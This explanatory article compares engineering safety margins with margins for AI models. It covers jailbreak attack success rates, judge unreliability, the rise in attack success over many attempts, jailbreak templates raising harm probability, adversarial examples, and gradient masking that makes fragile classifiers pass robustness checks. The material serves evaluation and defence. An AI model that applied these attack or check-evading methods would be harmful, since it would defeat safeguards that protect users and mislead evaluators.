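# Safety margins for AI systems: measuring how far a model is from unsafe output

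## What is a safety margin, and what must be specified before an AI system can have one?

A safety margin is the distance between a system's present state and the point at which it fails. The idea comes from engineering. Engineers design bridges, boilers and aircraft to withstand more than the heaviest load they expect, because loads vary, materials wear and calculations contain errors. Researchers now apply the idea to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal in a test shows only that the model refused at that moment, not how close it was to complying.

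Bridge owners in the United States calculate this distance in tons. The Federal Highway Administration's guide *Bridge Load Rating and Posting* (2018) gives the example of a county bridge and a semi-trailer truck that may legally weigh 36 tons. The bridge can safely carry 38 tons regularly, and its owner may never allow more than 64 tons on it. Dividing each limit by the truck's weight gives ratios of 1.06 and 1.78, so the bridge has 6% or 78% to spare, depending on which limit applies. In another example from the guide, an inspector finds that one member of a truss bridge has lost 15% of its cross-section to corrosion. Farmers cross this bridge at harvest with tractors and grain carts that often weigh more than 40 tons. The ratio for these vehicles is 0.85, which is too low, but ordinary trucks can still use the bridge.

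Nobody can state a margin for either bridge without fixing four things:

- a present state: the bridge as it stands today, corrosion included;
- an unsafe region: the conditions that count as failure, whose edge is the boundary (engineers call it the limit state);
- a measure of distance: here tons, or a ratio of tons;
- a disturbance that might cross that distance: a semi-trailer, or a tractor with a loaded grain cart.

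Inspection standards and weight laws determine most of these four things for a bridge, but the evaluator of a language model has to choose them, and each choice changes the result.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the answer ends. This random draw is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

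Temperature is a setting that rescales the model's raw scores before the software samples a token. At temperature zero, the software always chooses the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Higher temperatures increase the chance of choosing unlikely tokens.

A model turns a prompt into next-token probabilities through a series of processing steps called layers. Each layer passes on long lists of numbers, called activations, which encode what the model has computed so far. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record these activations.

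After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model will continue almost any prompt, including harmful ones. Developers therefore add refusal training, which makes the model more likely to decline dangerous requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the model produce what it was trained to refuse. Evaluators usually summarize a jailbreak test by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce an output they count as harmful.

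### State, distance and disturbance

A safety margin for a language model belongs to a model, a prompt and a set of sampling settings together, because the same model can answer the same prompt safely under some settings and harmfully under others. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the starting values for the random draw) at each temperature. Depending on the model, the response to between 18% and 28% of the requests changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% changed between seeds, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent labelling of the answers. In a smaller example, from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues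 (2026) sampled one model's answers to one prompt and found no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

Distance from unsafe output can be measured in several units. One is how much of a prompt has to change before the model stops refusing. Another is distance between the model's internal activations. *Geometry-Lite* (2026), for instance, compares how far a prompt's activations are from the average of known safe examples and from the average of known unsafe ones at each layer. A third is harm probability, the chance that a sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful. These units can't be converted into one another, and a model could look far from unsafe output in one but close to it in another.

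The disturbance can be random variation in sampling, a user who innocently rephrases a question, or an adversary who searches for a phrasing that works. An adversary's strength depends on the attack budget (the number of queries or attempts allowed) and on what the adversary can see of the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recommends that, before testing, evaluators write all this down in a probabilistic threat model, which states what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker cares about, how often each comes up, and what constraints the attacker works under. A measure of a model's resistance to attack is meaningless unless the attacker is described, just as a bridge's rating factor is meaningless unless the truck is specified.

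### The judge draws the boundary

The unsafe region of a language model is a set of answers that nobody can list, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. Evaluators therefore define the region indirectly, using a judge that labels one answer at a time as harmful or harmless. Nazeri and colleagues allow the judge to be anything that returns a label, such as a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. In current practice, the judge is often another general-purpose language model with written instructions.

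Word lists are quick to apply but crude. *GuidedBench* (2025) notes that a list of refusal words can count an answer as safe because it contains "cannot", and a list of agreeable words can count an answer as harmful because it contains "Sure". Human judges read for meaning, but they also need a rule. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and any answer rated 3 or higher counted as harmful, including partial help with many caveats. Instructions that would fail in practice also counted as harmful if the model had tried to comply. An evaluator who counted only working instructions as harmful would define a smaller unsafe region, and every model would then be further from it.

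The boundary between safe and unsafe output can move even when the definition of harm stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected answers from six models to 400 harmful requests and had a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label them under 12 differently worded sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful act. Depending on the wording, the judge labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of the same DeepSeek V3 answers harmful. For GPT-4.1, the share varied by only 2.1 points. Across categories, it varied by 39.6 points for requests for copyrighted text and not at all for harassment, where the judge found no harmful answers under any wording. Zhang had no human labels to compare with, so the experiment measures how much the wordings disagree but can't show which is right.

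*A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels for 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful during attacks on four open models. People judged 1,437 of these answers harmful and the other 5,205 harmless. Four other judges from the literature, tested on a balanced sample of these answers, were on average little more accurate than a coin toss. The sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so accuracy over a whole test would look much better. But an attack success rate is based on the number of flagged answers, so every harmless answer flagged by mistake raises it.

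Some evaluations give more consistent results across judges. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark on how well AI systems for robots understand physical risks, scores each field of an answer against fixed criteria, and changing the judge model shifted no result by more than 1.5 percentage points. *VEILED-SH* (2026), which tests responses to indirect expressions of self-harm, found gaps of 0.5 to 7.8 points between three judges using the same written policies. Detailed criteria probably help, though neither benchmark isolates their effect. Agreement between judges also doesn't guarantee that their scores are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but people disagreed with them.

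### When attack success rates can be compared

Much of what the public hears about which models are safer comes from comparing attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for these comparisons. The quantities behind the rates must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the rates must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

Their analogy for the first condition is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. A similar mismatch is easy to miss in AI testing because both numbers are called success rates. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an older one, but their attack sampled 392 answers per request and selected the one that looked most harmful, while the older attack got only one answer. If a single answer to some request has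 a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98%, so the larger number may reflect little more than extra attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled one model's answers to plain requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer counted as a success.

The second condition can fail at the level of the requests. In one widely used set of "harmful" prompts they found questions about how to use adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a company's policy would forbid. More often the trouble lies with the judge. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of truly harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. For one attempt per request, the expected measured rate is

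measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose two models both give harmful answers at a true rate of 0.5, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 0.60. If it catches 76% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 0.46. The first model appears less safe, even though the models are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%.

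### One refusal, two margins

Suppose two models receive the same dangerous request, and a judge that makes no mistakes grades their answers. The first model has a harm probability of 1 in 10, the second 1 in 100,000. An evaluator who samples one answer from each will most likely see two refusals and record both models as safe. With ten answers from each, the evaluator has a 65% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer from the first model. The evaluator would need about 69,000 answers from the second model for an even chance of seeing one. If a million people sent this request to each model, the first would give around 100,000 harmful answers and the second around ten.

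Something close to this happens with real models. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, put 100 harmful requests to four open models with greedy decoding and found an attack success rate of 0% for all four. They then estimated the harm probability by following the most likely openings of each answer and adding up the probabilities of those a judge labelled harmful. The estimates ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B, a hundredfold difference that did not show up under greedy decoding.

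Such a figure gives only part of the model's margin, because "how safe is it?" combines three questions: how far away the boundary is, how likely ordinary use is to cross it, and how hard an adversary must work to cross it. The corroded truss bridge shows that distance and likelihood can vary independently. It is too weak for loaded grain carts all year round, but the danger is slight if the harvest goes by another road. Likewise, a model's harm probability on a dangerous request is little guide to everyday risk unless we also know how often people send that request.

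Attackers pick the weakest spot and keep trying. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Any of these figures could be reported as the main result, but each applies to an attacker who makes a different number of attempts.

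A model that does well on plain requests may still do badly under attack. Kapoor and colleagues repeated their estimates with 18 known jailbreak templates and kept the highest value from any template. Qwen2.5-7B had looked far safer than Mistral-7B on plain requests (0.004 versus 0.211), but it looked less safe under the templates (0.907 versus 0.782).

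## How do engineers calculate a safety margin, and when does the number mislead?

Engineers compare the load at which a part fails, called its capacity, with the load it has to carry in service. Capacity divided by load is the factor of safety, and the margin of safety is that factor minus one. A beam that fails at 300 tons and has to carry 200 tons has a factor of 1.5 and a margin of 0.5, or 50%. A part is at its limit state when the load equals its capacity.

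One beam can have several limit states. *Reliability Analysis Principles*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), distinguishes two kinds. Ultimate limit states concern the most a structure can carry, and serviceability limit states concern normal use. A floor that sags until the plaster cracks has passed a serviceability limit, though it may be nowhere near collapse.

*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) dates numerical factors of safety to the second half of the 19th century, when the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. Some fields express the safety margin as a difference instead of a ratio. Aircraft in flight, for example, have to stay a minimum distance apart.

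The phrase "margin of safety" also has a second definition, which gives a different number for the same part. In NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022), the required factor is already inside the margin:

margin of safety = allowable load / (limit load × required factor) − 1.

Engineers can calculate a safety margin by dividing the allowable load by the limit load times a required safety factor, then subtracting one. The limit load is the largest load they expect in service. A part that only just meets the requirement has a margin of zero. If the allowable load is 300 tons, the limit load is 200 tons and the required factor is 1.4, the margin is 7%. A simpler definition, which leaves out the required factor, gives 50%.

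NASA requires higher safety factors for materials and methods that engineers trust less. The minimum against breaking is 1.4 for metal structures. It rises to 2.0 for joints and changes of thickness in safety-critical composite parts, and to 3.0 for glass in robotic spacecraft. Unpressurized glass that engineers check by analysis alone needs a factor of 5.0.

### Capacity and load as random quantities

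A factor of safety calculated from average values doesn't measure how likely failure is. Batches of steel differ in strength and traffic differs from day to day, so engineers treat the capacity R and the load S as random variables. JCSS calls the difference R − S, also a random variable, the safety margin. Failure occurs when it is below zero.

Suppose the capacity of a beam averages 300 tons with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread around the average) of 30, and the load averages 200 tons with a standard deviation of 40. Suppose also that both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and vary independently. The difference R − S then averages 100 tons, and its standard deviation is √(30² + 40²) = 50 tons. Zero lies two standard deviations below the average, and engineers call this count the reliability index, β:

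β = (mean of R − mean of S) / √((SD of R)² + (SD of S)²) = 100 / 50 = 2.

A normal variable falls more than two standard deviations below its average about 2.3% of the time, so the failure probability is about 2.3%.

Now suppose that stricter manufacturing and better traffic control halve both standard deviations, to 15 and 20 tons. The averages haven't changed, so the factor of safety is still 1.5. But the standard deviation of R − S is now 25 tons, β is 4, and the failure probability is about 3 in 100,000, roughly 700 times lower than for the first beam.

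*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* concludes that no single value of the safety factor has engineering significance except to mark where a distribution lies, and that the probability of failure should replace it. This criticism is somewhat unfair to working engineers, who rarely divide average capacity by average load. NASA's limit load, for example, is the largest anticipated load, and its allowable values for materials are meant to keep the risk from weak batches low. If an engineer takes the load two standard deviations above its average and the capacity two below, the first beam has a factor of 240/280, or 0.86, and fails the check. The second has 270/240, or 1.13, and passes. A factor based on cautious values therefore reflects the spread in load and capacity, but it doesn't give the probability of failure.

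Engineers often draw load and capacity as two bell curves and shade the overlap. The shaded area is not the failure probability, as Haukaas (2024) warns in *The Basic Reliability Problem*, and treating it as such can produce a large error. For the first beam, the overlap is about 15%, more than six times the true failure probability of 2.3%.

At the safe end of the scale, a small change in β means a large change in failure probability. A β of 3.1 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000, 4.2 to 1 in 100,000 and 5.2 to 1 in 10 million. For the most common design situation, JCSS's *Target Reliability* proposes a β of 4.2 over one year, so even the second beam would fall slightly short if its failure probability applied to a year. The proposed targets range from 3.1 to 4.7 and are set by weighing the cost of extra safety against the consequences of failure, so a silo that is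 expensive to strengthen gets a lower target than a hospital that is cheap to strengthen. Teaching slides for the code, JCSS's *Target Reliability* (2025), list the same values as current.

### One boundary, several values of β

The calculation above was easy because R − S is a simple difference. In most real structures, the limit state is a curved function of many variables, such as a beam's stiffness and length, so its average and standard deviation are hard to calculate exactly. An early shortcut, called linearising at the means, was to replace the function with a straight-line approximation at the variables' average values.

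This shortcut gives a different β for each way of writing the same failure condition, a serious flaw known as the invariance problem. For the beam, R/S − 1 is below zero exactly when R − S is below zero, as long as the load is positive. At the average values, R/S − 1 equals 0.5. One extra ton of capacity raises it by 1/200, or 0.005, and one extra ton of load lowers it by 300/200², or 0.0075. Multiplying these slopes by the standard deviations of 30 and 40 gives 0.15 and 0.30, which combine to √(0.15² + 0.30²) = 0.335. The shortcut gives a β of 0.5/0.335, or about 1.5, instead of 2.

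Other ways of writing the condition give other answers for the same beam:

| Failure when this is below zero | β from the shortcut | Implied failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| R − S | 2.00 | 2.3% |
| R/S − 1 | 1.49 | 6.8% |
| ln(R/S) | 1.81 | 3.5% |
| 1 − S/R | 2.24 | 1.3% |

The beam is the same in every row. In a similar example with correlated load and capacity, Haukaas's *Invariance Problem* (2024) gets β values of 1.15, 0.92 and 1.13 from three versions of one condition. The gap is wider in Song's *Topics in Structural Reliability*, where two ways of writing one failure condition give β values of 1.81 and 2.62, which imply failure probabilities of 3.5% and 0.44%.

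The error arises because the straight-line approximation is accurate near the average values, while failure happens some way from them. With the capacity at its average of 300 tons, the beam fails when the load reaches 300 tons, but the straight-line version of R/S − 1 reaches zero at 267 tons and so puts the failure boundary too low.

### The shortest distance to the boundary

In *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974), Hasofer and Lind removed β's dependence on which of several equivalent formulas describes the failure condition by measuring the distance to the failure boundary itself.

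The method begins by changing the units. Each variable becomes the number of standard deviations it lies from its average, so for the beam u = (R − 300)/30 and v = (S − 200)/40. In these standardised coordinates the average state is the origin, and one step in any direction is equally surprising. (If the variables are correlated, the change of coordinates has to remove the correlation as well.) The boundary R = S becomes the line

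100 + 30u − 40v = 0,

and the shortest distance from the origin to this line is 100/√(30² + 40²) = 2. Every formula in the table describes the same line, so every one of them now gives a β of 2.

The shortest path meets the boundary at u = −1.2, v = 1.6, where capacity has fallen from 300 to 264 tons and load has risen from 200 to 264, so a moderately weak beam is carrying a moderately heavy load. Engineers call this the design point or the most probable point of failure. In standardised coordinates, the probability density of normal variables depends only on the distance from the origin, so the nearest failing point also has the highest density. Failure with average capacity and a load of 300 tons is about a third as likely as failure at the design point. Failure with an average load and a capacity of only 200 tons is about 35 times less likely than at the design point.

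This point also shows where to spend money. Here the load and the capacity are 1.6 and 1.2 standard deviations from their means. Squaring these distances and dividing by β² gives shares of 64% and 36%, so uncertainty about the load contributes more to the danger than uncertainty about the steel. An engineer could not work this out from β = 2 alone.

For a curved boundary, a computer has to search for the nearest point. *FOSM & FORM* (Haukaas, 2024) describes a procedure that starts from a trial point and approximates the limit-state function there by a straight line. It then moves to the nearest point on the boundary of that approximation and repeats until the trial point lies on the true boundary and stops moving. For the beam, applying the procedure to R/S − 1 and starting at the averages gives distances of 1.49, 1.98 and 2.00 in the first three steps. The old shortcut is equivalent to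 stopping after the first step, at 1.49.

The first-order reliability method, or FORM, converts the final distance into a probability by treating the boundary as flat at the nearest point. Elishakoff and Hasofer (1985), in *On the Accuracy of Hasofer-Lind Reliability Index*, compared the index with exact solutions in several test cases and found extremely good agreement. But the shortest distance can be misleading about the probability of failure when the boundary curves around the average state. If failure lay two standard deviations away in every direction, β would still be 2. The true failure probability would be 13.5% with two variables and about 95% with ten, because the combined random variation in ten variables almost always exceeds two standard deviations. For boundaries like this, engineers use sampling methods such as subset simulation, which estimates the probability of a rare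 event through a series of more common ones.

Researchers also look for the nearest point on a boundary when they search for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. Their problem has thousands of variables, and they are usually concerned with an adversary who will go straight to that point.

### What the failure probability assumes

The failure probability depends heavily on the shape of the distributions far from their averages, where data are scarce. Suppose the averages and standard deviations for the two beams stay the same, but capacity and load follow lognormal distributions, which are slightly lopsided and can't go below zero. The first beam's failure probability rises from 2.3% to 2.9%, which few engineers would worry about. The second beam's rises from about 3 in 100,000 to about 12 in 100,000. The safer a design seems, the more its calculated failure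 probability depends on the choice of distribution, which the measurements may not settle.

Hansson gives this as a major reason engineers keep using safety factors even for dangers they would in theory prefer to treat with probabilities. Test data on a material are often too few to distinguish between plausible distributions. When two distributions fit the data equally well, JCSS recommends using the one that gives the lower reliability.

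Calculations for a single part can also mislead about the whole system. JCSS's *Reliability* distinguishes the reliability of a component with one main failure mode from that of a system with many. If a structure collapses whenever any member fails, its chance of collapse grows with the number of members. A hundred independent members like the second beam would have a combined failure probability of about 0.3%, though each has only a 3 in 100,000 chance of failing. Structures with spare load paths are less likely to collapse, because the remaining members can carry the load when one fails.

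Finally, the probability holds only if the engineer's model is right. The JCSS targets explicitly exclude failures caused by human error or ignorance, which separate measures, such as supervision of design and construction, have to guard against. Vrouwenvelder (2014) writes in *Reliability based structural design* that reliability theory should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty, but practitioners also rely on other safety concepts, such as robust design.

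### Gain and phase margins in control systems

Control engineers instead measure how far a system is from becoming unstable. An autopilot compares an aircraft's heading with the desired one and moves the rudder to reduce the difference. If it corrects too strongly or too late, each correction overshoots by more than the last. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the correction can change before this happens. The phase margin is how much additional lag the system can tolerate, measured in degrees of one cycle of oscillation.

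Engineers can read both margins from a plot of how the system responds to oscillations of different frequencies. Each margin measures the system's tolerance for only one kind of change, so a system with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable when the gain and the lag both change a little. Similarly, the beam is more likely to fail from a somewhat high load combined with a somewhat low capacity than from either alone.

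By the 1970s, control engineers had a controller design, the linear-quadratic regulator, that seemed to provide margins automatically. It minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort, assuming that the controller can observe the complete state of the system. Under that assumption, the controller is guaranteed to remain stable when its gain is multiplied by any number greater than one half, and to have a phase margin of at least 60 degrees.

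Real controllers usually work from incomplete and noisy measurements. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design therefore adds a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates the hidden state from those measurements. The combination is still optimal on average, given the assumed model and noise, but this left open whether it also kept some guaranteed margin.

In 1978 John Doyle, then working for Honeywell, showed that it does not. Doyle's counterexample is a small system with two state variables. Let m be the actual gain divided by the gain that the designer assumed, so that m = 1 when the model is exactly right. Stability requires

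m < 1 + 1/(d × f), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ),

where q is the weight the designer puts on errors and σ is the strength of the disturbances the designer assumes. If both equal 1, a gain about 6% higher than assumed makes the system unstable. If both equal 10,000, an excess of about 0.01% is enough. Larger values shrink the tolerance further, without limit, so no minimum margin holds for all LQG controllers.

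In this example, raising these two settings makes the design more sensitive to error, although control engineers had often raised them because they expected the opposite. The LQG controller is the best possible one for the system in the designer's model, but the optimisation doesn't reward tolerance of differences between the model and the actual system, which is what a margin measures. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each controller they build.

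### What makes an engineering margin trustworthy

NASA's standard applies only to structures that meet certain preconditions, without which a factor of 1.4 would mean little. Engineers must have defined the service environment and limit loads well. Current methods must be able to analyse the design, and engineers must know how its materials behave under the expected conditions. Manufacturers must follow aerospace process controls, and a test article should resemble the flight hardware as closely as is practical.

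NASA generally wants both analysis and tests. Engineers can either load a separate copy of the structure to its full design load, including the factor of safety, or test the flight hardware itself above the expected load but below the point of permanent damage, then inspect it. The standard allows exceptions for some metal structures, for instance if they are simple and their loads are well known. But a larger safety factor alone doesn't justify skipping the test, because the test provides evidence that the calculation describes the actual structure.

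Engineers also have to know how the structure might fail. Hansson lists five things a safety factor is supposed to cover: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, flaws in the theory of a known kind of failure, unknown kinds of failure, and human error. Probability distributions can describe much of the variation in loads and materials, but they are much less useful for the other three, which all involve mistakes in the theory or in how people apply it. Hansson points out that it is hard to see how a calculation could include a correction for the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong.

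Hansson illustrates the problem with an imaginary shipbuilder who has a convincing design for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. On those figures, the ship should sail without them. Hansson argues that a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis could be wrong and the result would be a disaster. An advocate of probabilistic design would reply that the money could save more lives elsewhere, and that engineers who ignore such figures have no principled way to decide when to stop adding protection.

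Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic analysis and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and comparing protective measures, even when it can't provide an objective probability of failure. Safety factors cover dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. NASA favors safety factors more strongly. In its standard, it describes them as adequate based on experience and requires case-by-case approval for any probabilistic criterion that would supplement or replace them.

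### Loads that search for the weak point

All the calculations so far also assume that the load doesn't depend on where the structure is weak. This holds for wind and traffic, even when they are severe, but not when someone chooses the load to make the structure fail. The first beam has a 2.3% probability of failure when the load varies at random. An adversary who can apply any load up to 280 tons will apply 280 every time, which raises the failure probability to 25%, even though the beam, its factor of safety and its β haven't changed. A load that heavy occurs by chance only about 2% of the time.

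Safety engineers often leave deliberate attacks out of their calculations. JCSS's *The Robustness Requirement* gives guidance on fires, explosions and human errors but excludes terrorism and war, on the grounds that a suitable destructive act can succeed against any design. The Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI, follows international practice in setting no requirements on the risks of war, terror and sabotage in its *Probabilistic Safety Analysis (PSA)* (2019). One attempt to bring safety and security together is Sandia National Laboratories' *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024), which discusses cyber threats alongside concepts of margin from nuclear engineering, including plants' margins against earthquakes.

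Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, explain that adding an attacker to an ordinary risk calculation doesn't work because an attacker, unlike an earthquake, may respond to the calculation itself. Suppose the defender's experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them. The two attacks that the experts called most likely then have a probability of zero.

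Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between plan A, which both sides initially give a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which they give 60%. Without added defenses, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can defend heavily against one plan, which would cut its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would cut the toll of either to 200,000. A standard analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends defending heavily against it.

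Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker then uses it. Otherwise, the attacker switches to A. Defending B heavily saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending both targets lightly saves 576,000. The standard recommendation to defend B heavily is now the worse choice, even though the original estimates of 30% and 60% were correct. Someone attacking a language model can find out whether a plan works simply by sending a prompt and reading the answer.

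Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation instead. The defender lists the attack probabilities that could be right, depending on what the attacker might learn, and chooses the defence whose worst expected loss across those probabilities is smallest. The defender no longer has to predict a single probability for each attack, but still has to work out what an attacker could discover. The calculation also omits any method of attack that nobody has thought of, just as β omits unknown failure modes.

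## What does a margin measure in an image classifier, and does it predict robustness?

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" and "truck". It computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest. Researchers use "margin" for two different properties. The score margin is the gap between the top class's score and the runner-up's. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the image that changes the output class. An engineer would recognise the input margin as a safety margin, but it is very hard to compute, whereas the score margin is available every time the classifier runs.

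### Score and distance in a linear classifier

Consider a classifier with only two inputs and one score:

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.

A linear classifier with the score f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 chooses one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative, so the boundary is the line where f(x) = 0. At the point (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. Dividing this by the length of the weight vector, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the distance to the boundary, which is 4. The nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). The same division gave the reliability index of the beam.

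Multiplying the whole formula by 10 changes neither the decisions nor the boundary, but it raises the score at (3, 4) from 20 to 200. It also raises the length of the weight vector from 5 to 50, so the distance to the boundary is still 4. A score of 200 therefore doesn't show that an input is safer than a score of 20 does, unless we also know how quickly the score falls as the input changes.

The distance also depends on how we measure change. The figure of 4 is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. If we instead measure it by the largest change to any single input, the distance is 20/7, or about 2.86, because the decision changes once both inputs have fallen by that amount. Research on images uses both measures, with pixel values as the inputs.

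Support vector machines, a method from the 1990s, build the input margin into training. Many lines may separate two groups of training examples, and the method chooses the one farthest from its nearest example. New examples will differ a little from the training examples, and a wide gap leaves room for those differences. Scaling up the weights would raise the scores without moving the line, so the method fixes the scale by requiring every training example to score at least 1 on the correct side. It then makes the weights as small as it can under that requirement. The nearest example lies at a distance of 1 divided by the length of the weight vector, so the smallest weights give the widest gap.

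Theorists understand well how the margin relates to accuracy on new examples for these machines, as Mouton, Theunissen and Davel note in *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023). For some newer classifiers, the distance from an input to the decision boundary can also be calculated exactly. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes a type that compares each input with a limited set of stored examples, so a simple formula gives the distance.

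### Estimating the distance in a deep network

Deep networks have curved decision boundaries in spaces with thousands of dimensions. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which gives 3,072 dimensions. For a common type of network, determining whether any change to an image below a given size can alter its predicted class is NP-complete, as Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). This means no known method is fast in every case.

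Researchers therefore often treat the scores as if they changed at a constant rate:

estimated distance = (top score − runner-up's score) / ‖gradient of this gap‖.

The gradient is the list of rates at which the gap changes with each coordinate, and the bars stand for its length. In the linear example the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so the estimate is exact.

On a curved function, the estimate can be too low or too high. For example, the score x² − 1, with a single input x, reaches zero at x = 1. At x = 3 the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the estimated distance is 8/6 ≈ 1.33, but the true distance is 2. The score √x − 1 also reaches zero at x = 1. At x = 9 the score is 2 and the slope is 1/6, so the estimated distance is 12, but the true distance is 8.

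An algorithm called DeepFool reduces the error in the straight-line estimate of the distance to the boundary. It takes a step towards the estimated boundary, recalculates the gradient there and repeats. Engineers use a similar search to find a beam's most probable point of failure. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that errors in the straight-line estimate can change how networks rank against each other.

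### Attacks give upper bounds

In the early 2010s, one research group showed that deliberate changes to an input can make support vector machines and neural networks misclassify it. Another group independently found that deep image classifiers misclassify images even after changes too small for people to notice. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples and an algorithm that searches for them an attack.

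Attacks give upper bounds on the input margin, while a guarantee of safety needs a lower bound, as Goodfellow points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). If an attack finds an altered image at a distance of 0.3 that gets a different label, the margin is at most 0.3. If the attack finds nothing within 0.3, the margin could still be 0.1, because the attack tried only some of the possible changes.

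These upper bounds have often been far too high. In 2020, the creators of AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that became the standard test, used it to retest more than 50 defended models. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that for most of them, the original robustness figures were more than 10 percentage points too high.

One cause is gradient masking. Many attacks follow the gradient because it points to the small changes that reduce the score fastest. A defence masks the gradient by making it zero, noisy or misleading without moving the boundary further away. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticises such defences for targeting weaknesses in particular attacks instead of eliminating adversarial examples.

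Gradient masking also undermined CLEVER, an early method for estimating a lower bound without attacks. CLEVER measures the gradient at many random points near an image to estimate the steepest slope there. It then divides the score margin by this slope to estimate how far the image can move before the decision changes.

Goodfellow's counterexample rounds each pixel value to one of, say, 255 levels before passing the image to an ordinary, fragile network. The rounding hardly affects the network's decisions. But the rounded value is constant except where it jumps from one level to the next, so the gradient is zero at almost every point that CLEVER samples. CLEVER therefore rates the network as extremely robust, although it is as fragile as before.

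The same effect occurs in the linear classifier if it rounds both inputs to the nearest whole number before computing the score. At (3, 4) the score is still 20, but the gradient is zero, so the estimated distance is infinite even though the decision changes about 3.5 units away.

CLEVER's theory assumes a function without sudden jumps, which seems to rule out this example. Goodfellow answers that steep ramps can replace the jumps. The function then meets the assumption, and if the ramps are narrow enough, CLEVER will almost never sample a point on a ramp. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that when CLEVER samples many random points, some will probably fall outside a region of masked gradients, but acknowledges that layers such as rounding remain a concern.

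The reply is partly convincing, since an evaluator who knows about a rounding step can remove it before measuring. But numerical errors can also hide gradients by accident, and a CLEVER score doesn't show when this has happened. As Goodfellow points out, CLEVER only estimates a bound and doesn't establish one.

### Proofs give lower bounds

A proof can show that no input change smaller than a certain size, called the certified radius, alters the classifier's decision. The input margin is then at least as large as the certified radius.

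One kind of proof limits how strongly the network can amplify a change. A network has a Lipschitz constant L if moving the image by a distance d never moves its list of scores by more than L × d. For Euclidean distance, Brau and colleagues give the result

certified radius = score margin / (L × √2).

The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the top score falls while the runner-up's score rises. A network with L = 1 and a score margin of 1 has a certified radius of 0.71.

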